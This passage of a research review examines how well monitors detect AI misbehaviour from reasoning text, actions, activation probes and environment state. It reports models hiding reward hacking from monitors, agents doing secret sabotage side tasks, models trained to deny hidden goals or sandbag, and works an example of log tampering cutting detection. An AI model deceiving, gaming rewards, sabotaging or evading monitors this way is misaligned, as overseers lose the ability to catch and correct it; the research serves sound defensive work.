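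Some of the differences between environments may be noise. OpenAI reports a score for any outcome test with at least three positive cases, and with three cases a single miss lowers the true-positive rate by 33 percentage points.

The trend also appears in UK AISI's tests of models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, says that several of the properties that make these systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. In May the institute had published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how the foundations of oversight were likely to weaken. The system card cites UK AISI evaluations suggesting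 that the time horizon without reasoning may have grown about tenfold with Astra.

### Which parts of training reduce what the text reveals?

Reinforcement learning on final results alone leaves a model free to write whatever reasoning helps it succeed. Rewarding the reasoning itself is the clearest danger, as in the experiments where models learned to hide their cheating from a monitor. Korbak and colleagues describe weaker forms of the same pressure. Training the final answer to look good can affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in training tasks may also favour models whose cheating the monitor misses, over many training runs.

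Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

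These figures show how misleading a monitor could become during training. Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as their signs. For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 were mentioned in the reasoning. By the end there were 126 hacks, of which 80 were mentioned. A monitor that counted mentions would have reported a 10% fall in hacking. Its maximum true-positive rate fell from 89% to 64%. The maximum for an ideal reader of the whole text may have fallen by less, because other features of the reasoning could still distinguish hacks from honest work.

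The effect of reinforcement learning that doesn't reward the reasoning text is harder to predict. In OpenAI's March tests, a small open model's control over its reasoning fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is fairly confident that nothing significant in the training graded the reasoning directly. The amount of such training therefore doesn't determine whether control rises or falls.

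OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) links each proxy to different stages of development. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control. How much a model can do without writing depends more on pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. This capacity increases with some architectural changes and as perplexity falls. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

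draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for a strong correlation between low perplexity and reasoning without text. There is a plausible mechanism. Books and web pages often state a result without the working, so a model that predicts them well has to do some of the working internally. The correlation alone can't establish this, because newer models tend to be better at both things. But if the mechanism is right, the ability grows out of the main goal of pretraining, and developers can't easily train it away.

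### Will the decline continue?

Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, first author of the 2025 position paper, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to models becoming more intelligent rather than to changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. If he is right, monitorability will probably keep falling as models improve. If architecture is a large part of the cause, developers could choose designs that keep more of the reasoning in text. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, according to draganover, and OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes increase how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether architectures that reason without text will become dominant.

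The best argument for optimism is that models still seem to need text for long and difficult plans, and can't yet disguise the text they need. Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning, as Anwar and colleagues did. OpenAI suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require written reasoning, but that category is growing. With a horizon of about 30 minutes, it includes anything a person could work out in that time, such as how to weaken a test or describe a risky change as routine. Korbak wrote on X that CoT monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

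OpenAI also points out that most of the worrying results come from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra otherwise misbehaves less than Sol. Part of the evidence for better behaviour comes from a monitor that judged the models' chains of thought. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, it flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This would explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour at less than half the rate it caught Sol's.

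That is possible but probably isn't the whole explanation, because Astra also did better in tests based on the model's actions. In one, agents faced extremely hard hacking challenges and could cheat by attacking a decoy service outside the task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did.

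## Do reasoning, activations and environment state improve detection in practice?

In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to judge than Sol's but its actions were easier, so an overseer needs to know how much each input contributes. Researchers can measure this by giving monitors the same cases with and without one input. In most of these experiments, the extra input raised the catch rate. The gain may have come from new evidence, which raises the limit on what a monitor can detect, or from the same evidence in a form that was easier to use, which doesn't.

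### Adding reasoning to actions

In March 2025, OpenAI compared monitors that read only an agent's actions with monitors that also read its reasoning, and found that the reasoning made reward hacking much easier to catch. METR made a similar comparison in its monitorability evaluations of January 2026. Each agent had a main task, such as looking up an election result, and a secret side task, such as installing a software package with a known security hole, which it tried to complete without alerting the monitor. The attribute to detect was whether the agent was doing anything besides its main task. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs, and measured catch rates on runs in which the side task succeeded.

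Monitors that saw only GPT-5's actions caught 52% of these runs on average, and monitors that also saw its reasoning caught 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages were 72% and 78%. Claude was easier to catch from its actions alone, and METR had only summaries of its reasoning, so the smaller gain doesn't show that Claude's full reasoning reveals less. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, seeing GPT-5's reasoning would raise the share of alarms that are correct from about 1.0% to 1.6%.

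The size of the gain is uncertain. METR first published averages of 30% and 88% for GPT-5, which implied a gain twice as large, and corrected them in July 2026. The evaluation used only six main tasks and nine side tasks. The thresholds are also noisy, because about six of the 120 innocent runs determine where a 5% threshold falls.

Some of the gain probably comes from new information. As the monitor, GPT-5 tended to miss runs in which the agent did most of the side task in its reasoning and then wrote a short answer in a notes file. One side task was to count the odd numbers in a list of seven. A monitor that sees only the actions sees a digit in a file, which an innocent agent could also have written.

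Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, made this comparison with a much larger set of runs. They told three AI models to pass the automated checks on command-line tasks without doing the work, and collected 3,632 runs in which a model succeeded. They also collected 2,352 honest runs. GPT-5.4 then gave each run a suspicion score. It scored the cheating runs in three versions, always with the same instructions.

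| Version of the cheating runs | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.968 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to omit mentions of hacking | 0.947 | 62% |
| Commands and their results only | 0.917 | 44% |

Without commentary, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.88 for cheats by Gemini 3.1 Pro but only from 0.98 to 0.95 for those by GPT-5.4.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers seem to have removed reasoning only from the cheating runs, since the honest runs have the same average score in every row. A monitor that flagged every run that lacked commentary would then have been right every time in the last row. GPT-5.4 evidently didn't do this, but its threshold came from honest runs that still had their commentary. If that commentary makes honest runs look less suspicious, removing it from them too would raise the threshold and cut the catch rate below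 44%.

In the first row, according to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), the judge also saw the prompt that told the agent to cheat, so part of the drop from 82% to 62% may come from removing that prompt. The drop from 62% to 44% is a better estimate of what the remaining reasoning contributed.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* also shows how removing an input from a trained monitor can exaggerate that input's value. Its classifier was trained on runs that included reasoning, and its AUROC fell to 0.62 when the reasoning was removed. GPT-5.4 scored 0.917 without the reasoning, so the commands still contained plenty of evidence. The paper acknowledges that the drop shows only that this classifier had learned to rely on reasoning. A fair comparison needs a second classifier trained without reasoning.

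### Which cheats need the reasoning?

How much reasoning helps a monitor varies widely between kinds of cheat, so an average over all cheats can mislead. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) studied 1,095 of the cheating runs from *Terminal Wrench*, all by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It classed a cheat as dependent on reasoning if a monitor that saw the reasoning caught it and another that didn't see the reasoning missed it. About 23% of the cheats met this definition, and the paper describes the other 77% as visible from the actions alone.

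Detection depended on reasoning for 34% of cheats that left out required work, but for only 9% of cheats that tampered with programs or measurements. A command that writes the expected answer into the output file reveals the cheat, whereas a command that copies a file looks ordinary even if the agent skipped the processing that the task required.

The 23% depends on the monitors as well as the evidence. GPT-5.4-nano was given the reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given only the actions, so both the model and the evidence changed. When Shiromani and Richter varied the action-only monitor and the false-positive rate, the share ranged from 9.7% to 43.7%. The remaining 77% also includes any cheats that GPT-5.4-nano missed despite having the reasoning.

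Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 96% of the dependent cheats once it could read the reasoning, with a false-positive rate of 8.4%. Without the reasoning it caught none, because the researchers had selected cases that it missed. Selecting cases this way exaggerates the gain, but an increase to 96% is too large to be mainly due to selection.

Reasoning also reveals influences that a final answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied models that received misleading hints. A monitor that reads only the visible answer misses more than half of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The answer acknowledged a hint that the reasoning didn't in just 0.5% of cases, and neither acknowledged it in 11.8%. These figures measure how often the models acknowledged hints, and they don't include a false-positive rate for a monitor that looks for such acknowledgments.

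*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* likewise reports much lower scores for monitors that read only a model's actions than for monitors that read its reasoning. The difference depends on the model and task, though. On a set of legal questions, the actions of a model with 2.6 billion parameters scored at least 95% with four, six or eight loops. The score for a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 93% with four loops to 32% with eight. (A monitor that always blames the hint also scores highly.)

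### From catch rates to ceilings

Since total variation distance (TV) limits the gap between true-positive and false-positive rates, any measured pair of rates gives a lower bound on TV. With GPT-5's actions and reasoning, METR's monitors on average caught 80% of side tasks and flagged 5% of innocent runs. TV is then at least 0.75, so an ideal monitor would have a balanced accuracy of at least 87.5%. With actions alone, the average monitor caught 52%, which gives a TV of at least 0.47 and a ceiling of at least 73.5%. (Sampling error affects both figures.)

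METR's experiment shows that reasoning helped the monitors it tested. The 14-point gap between the two figures doesn't show that reasoning raised the ceiling, because both figures are minimums. The ceiling for actions alone could be anywhere from 73.5% to 100%, so a better monitor might catch 80% of these side tasks without seeing any reasoning. Showing that reasoning raised the ceiling would require an upper limit on detection from actions alone, which could come from runs whose actions look the same with and without a side task.

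An AUROC also gives a lower bound on TV. Rearranging the earlier limit on the area under the curve gives

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

In *Terminal Wrench*, the judge's 44% catch rate on commands and their results, at a 5% false-positive rate, implies a TV of at least 0.39. Its AUROC of 0.917 implies at least 0.59. For the complete runs, the 82% catch rate at the same false-positive rate implies at least 0.77. Removing the reasoning therefore appears to lower TV by 0.38 if both bounds come from the catch rates, but by 0.18 if we use the higher bound for each input. Much of the evidence in the commands must show up at higher false-positive rates. An overseer who can't accept more false alarms would still see the catch rate fall from 82% to 44%.

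Monitors given less of a transcript have often done better than monitors given all of it. By Blackwell's ordering, this can't happen to an ideal monitor, but a real one may overlook one suspicious command among thousands of lines, or assume that a side task is legitimate because the agent discusses it openly.

For example, suppose a monitor catches 80% of sabotage when it reads selected excerpts and 65% when it reads the full transcript, with a 5% false positive rate both times. The first result implies that TV is at least 0.75 for the excerpts. TV is also at least 0.75 for the full transcript, because the transcript contains the excerpts, even though the second result establishes only 0.60. An overseer who tests several subsets of the inputs on the same cases can therefore apply the highest resulting lower bound to the complete set.

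### Predicting unsafe answers from activations

In experiments on activations, too, better detection may come from new evidence or from easier extraction of evidence the monitor already had. In 2025, Parrack and colleagues used a measure called the black-to-white boost, which Shiromani and Richter describe as the amount by which a probe of a model's activations outperforms the model's stated verdict. A large boost is a good reason to use a probe, but it may reflect the probe's training more than its input.

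In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer a harmful request safely. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, had the model answer from that point, and used automated judges to label the answer. A probe read the activations at the end of each sentence, while text monitors read the request and the same reasoning.

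The scores here are F1 for identifying safe answers, which combines precision with the share of safe answers found. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 69 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, while GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 and a text classifier trained for the task scored 44. The gap between the probe and the trained classifier was smaller on HarmBench, where they scored 74 and 65. The probe's reading after 20 sentences could also predict an answer the model gave up to 50 sentences later.

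People found the task hard too. The probe, trained on 100 examples, outperformed seven computer science students who judged 60 examples. The students who had studied the labelled training examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on superficial cues such as the length of the reasoning.

The probe's lead depends partly on the measure. On StrongREJECT, it also had the highest F1 for two other models, but the area under its precision-recall curve was no higher than the best text classifier's. An F1 score alone doesn't determine the true-positive and false-positive rates, so it gives no direct bound on TV.

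The probe did better because the model had already processed the text into a form from which a simple classifier could extract the answer. The activations can't add information about the answer, because the request and the reasoning text determine a known model's activations.

### Training or activations?

Most comparisons of this kind test a trained probe against a language model that has not been trained for the task. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), for example, compares its probe with GPT-5-nano, which received the hinted prompt, the complete reasoning, the answer and a description of what to look for. If the probe does better in such a comparison, the reason could be its training or its access to activations.

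Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, separated the two by also training a text classifier. An agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token for deploying software, which its operator has told it never to share. Another agent asks for the secret over up to 20 rounds. The attribute to detect is whether the first agent's next message or action will contain the secret.

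The probe reads the activations just before the agent starts to write. Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed yes-or-no questions with a probability, reads the conversation so far with the secret masked. The third detector is a simple text classifier that uses the words in the conversation but ignores their order. It was trained on the same labelled cases as the probe. The next table gives the AUROCs of all three on scenarios that were not used to train the probe or the text classifier.

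| Detector | Trained on labels | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Yes | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Word-based text classifier | Yes | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Jev | No | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The text classifier has a slight advantage in this table because Raghav reports whichever of its two versions did better on each model. Even so, activations can account for at most a small part of the probe's lead over Jev. Jev's score of 0.40 means it tended to rate real leaks as less likely to be leaks than other messages written under the same pressure. When Jev also read the reasoning for the current message, its AUROC rose to 0.60, while a probe on the activations during that reasoning scored 0.93.

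On a separate set of test runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the steps in runs where the agent never leaked. TV is therefore at least 0.76. With only 38 leaks, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 67% to 91%, so a cautious lower bound on TV is about 0.6.

The bound of 0.76 also applies to the conversation text, since the text determines these activations. Jev caught 10 of the 38 leaks and flagged 4.8% of the steps in runs without a leak, which alone would show only that the TV for the text is at least 0.21. An overseer who had tested only Jev might have concluded that the text contained little warning. In the same test, the word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 without using activations, which implies a TV of at least 0.72.

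The probe also doesn't reliably distinguish forbidden disclosures from permitted ones. Immediately after the agent read the secret, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures, whether or not the operator allowed them. At other times it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. Raghav concludes that it mostly detects a coming disclosure. If it were used to detect that the agent is about to break a rule, it would have many more false positives wherever sharing is sometimes allowed.

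The warning also comes late. On Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.75 when it predicted a leak one step ahead, and 0.53 when it predicted whether the agent would ever leak. The 0.53 could be the ceiling for early prediction, since the agent's later behaviour depends partly on chance and on what the other agent says, or it could be a limit of the probe.

### Activations against text in sabotage tests

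In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 153,000 labelled conversations in which an assistant did or didn't state something it had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on agents that had secret side tasks. After each action, they checked for a lie about it by adding a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and comparing the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

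On SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. On a second test, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The probe's advantage was clearer at a strict threshold. With a 1% false-positive rate and Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the side task onwards than the text monitor Kimi K3 did. The researchers chose each threshold using the same steps they tested on, which may make both catch rates slightly too high.

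The comparison used different monitors with different training. The text monitors were not trained for the task, whereas the probes were, and their performance showed no sign of levelling off as Hollinsworth and colleagues added training data. The strongest commercial models did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. That would be a weakness in deployment, but it doesn't show how much evidence the text contains.

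The inputs also favoured the probes, because Kimi K3 wasn't given the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, which holds its standing instructions. The agent's activations depend on everything in its context, probably including the instruction to do the side task. That instruction alone can't identify guilty steps, because steps before the side task began also counted as innocent. But a monitor given the instruction could recognise the side task much more easily. Part of the probes' lead may therefore come from information that an overseer could have given Kimi K3 as text.

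Reasoning also helped probes in a separate test, in which models changed their answers to match a hint and the probes judged whether the new answer contradicted the model's earlier belief. Keeping the reasoning in the context raised every probe's AUROC on both models where the researchers tried it.

### One denial from two models

In another of their experiments, the activations did carry information that the text lacked. The researchers fine-tuned a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. A second model, with a different hidden goal, truthfully denied favouring Bird Labs. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure and content, so a reader who didn't know which model had written a denial couldn't tell from the text whether it was true.

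The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. TV is therefore at least 0.91 for the activations, and it is zero for the text if the true and false denials are the same. Unlike the comparison of actions and reasoning, this experiment fixes what the text can reveal, so it shows that activations raised the ceiling on balanced accuracy from 50% to at least 95.5%.

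This fits the exception for uncertainty about the network, since anyone who could identify the model from its activations could answer the question without detecting a lie. But the probe was trained on other kinds of falsehood, without labels identifying the models, so it probably responded to something about the denial itself.

The probe failed when the same model, in some sense, believed its own denial. The researchers had trained the model to favour Bird Labs only when its instructions described the user as a business customer. When the user was on the free tier, the model denied having the goal, and the probe caught just 2% of these denials at a 2% false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a persona without the hidden goal for free users. The hidden behaviour is still present in the network's weights, so an overseer could find it by testing the model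 with both kinds of user, but the activations from a single conversation may not reveal it.

Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908. A simpler method, which compared the probabilities each model gave to admitting and to denying its goal, had a median of 0.913. An overseer who can see those probabilities may therefore get much of the same information without a probe. The probabilities show how close the model came to admitting the goal, whereas its visible denial shows only which answer was more likely.

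The probes did worst on a model that had learned to underperform at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers take this as a sign that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal until the example was in its context. If so, the probes scored low because the activations lacked the information without the example, and a better probe wouldn't have helped.

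An earlier failure came instead from how the probes were designed and trained. Cooney and colleagues (2026) had found probes ineffective on seven of the eight models. Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results for most of the same hidden goals by using more varied training data and probes that read many layers and tokens. The information was there during the first study, but those probes missed it. Activations may become more valuable as other evidence weakens, given the decline in monitorability that Taylor and colleagues report, but a failed probe is no better evidence than a failed text monitor that there is nothing to find.

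### Adding the state of the environment

For many attributes, the environment state is the most direct evidence. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built text games in which agents can use a simulated file system. In some games they hid a file with the solution, and a fixed rule recorded a hack whenever the agent read it. In others they left a bug in the game's source code and recorded whether the agent exploited it. Averaged across 12 AI models, agents read the hidden solution in 12.7% of runs and exploited the bug in 34.8%.

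A transcript would also show the agent opening the file. The rule adds knowledge about the environment, namely that this file holds the answer and that the agent has no legitimate reason to read it. As in the file-deletion example, the action and the state of the file together reveal whether the agent misbehaved. But the method can record only the hacks its designers planted, so an agent that found a different exploit would look honest.

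The hack rates describe how the agents behave, not how much a transcript monitor would gain from the file records. That gain is hard to measure because researchers often use the environment to decide which cases count as bad. If a hack is any program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, a monitor that sees both sets of results is always right, because those results determine the label. Researchers therefore need labels from a separate source. For example, they could secretly instruct some agents to cheat, then give monitors the transcript with or without the file changes.

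Shiromani and Richter provide some evidence that information from outside the transcript helps. When the actions didn't reveal the cheating and the reasoning gave an innocent account of it, monitors limited to the transcript missed most cases, and only outside information helped much. This is plausible for cheats that consist of leaving work out, because a separate test can establish whether a program does what the task required, whatever the agent wrote about it.

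That advantage depends on the agent being unable to alter the evidence. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent AI systems that attacked other companies left plenty of evidence in their reasoning, logs and other records, which made the attacks much easier to notice. Rein thinks this may not last, and argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display an agent's activity as security-critical infrastructure.

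Tampering with logs can sharply reduce detection. Suppose a monitor reading a server's logs catches 90% of incidents with a 1% false-positive rate. The agent then starts restoring the logs after 80% of incidents, so that they look exactly like logs from honest work. The monitor still catches 90% of the 20% of incidents with unaltered logs, but it flags only 1% of the rest, so its overall catch rate falls to 18.8%. The total variation distance between logs from bad and good cases falls to a fifth of its earlier value, so it is at most 0.2. No monitor that reads only these logs can then have a balanced accuracy above 60%.

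Real tampering may be less thorough, and a clumsy edit can itself be a sign of misbehaviour. An overseer can also send a copy of each log entry to a machine that the agent can't reach. A monitor that reads the copy then has the original 90% catch rate, and comparing the two versions shows which entries the agent changed.
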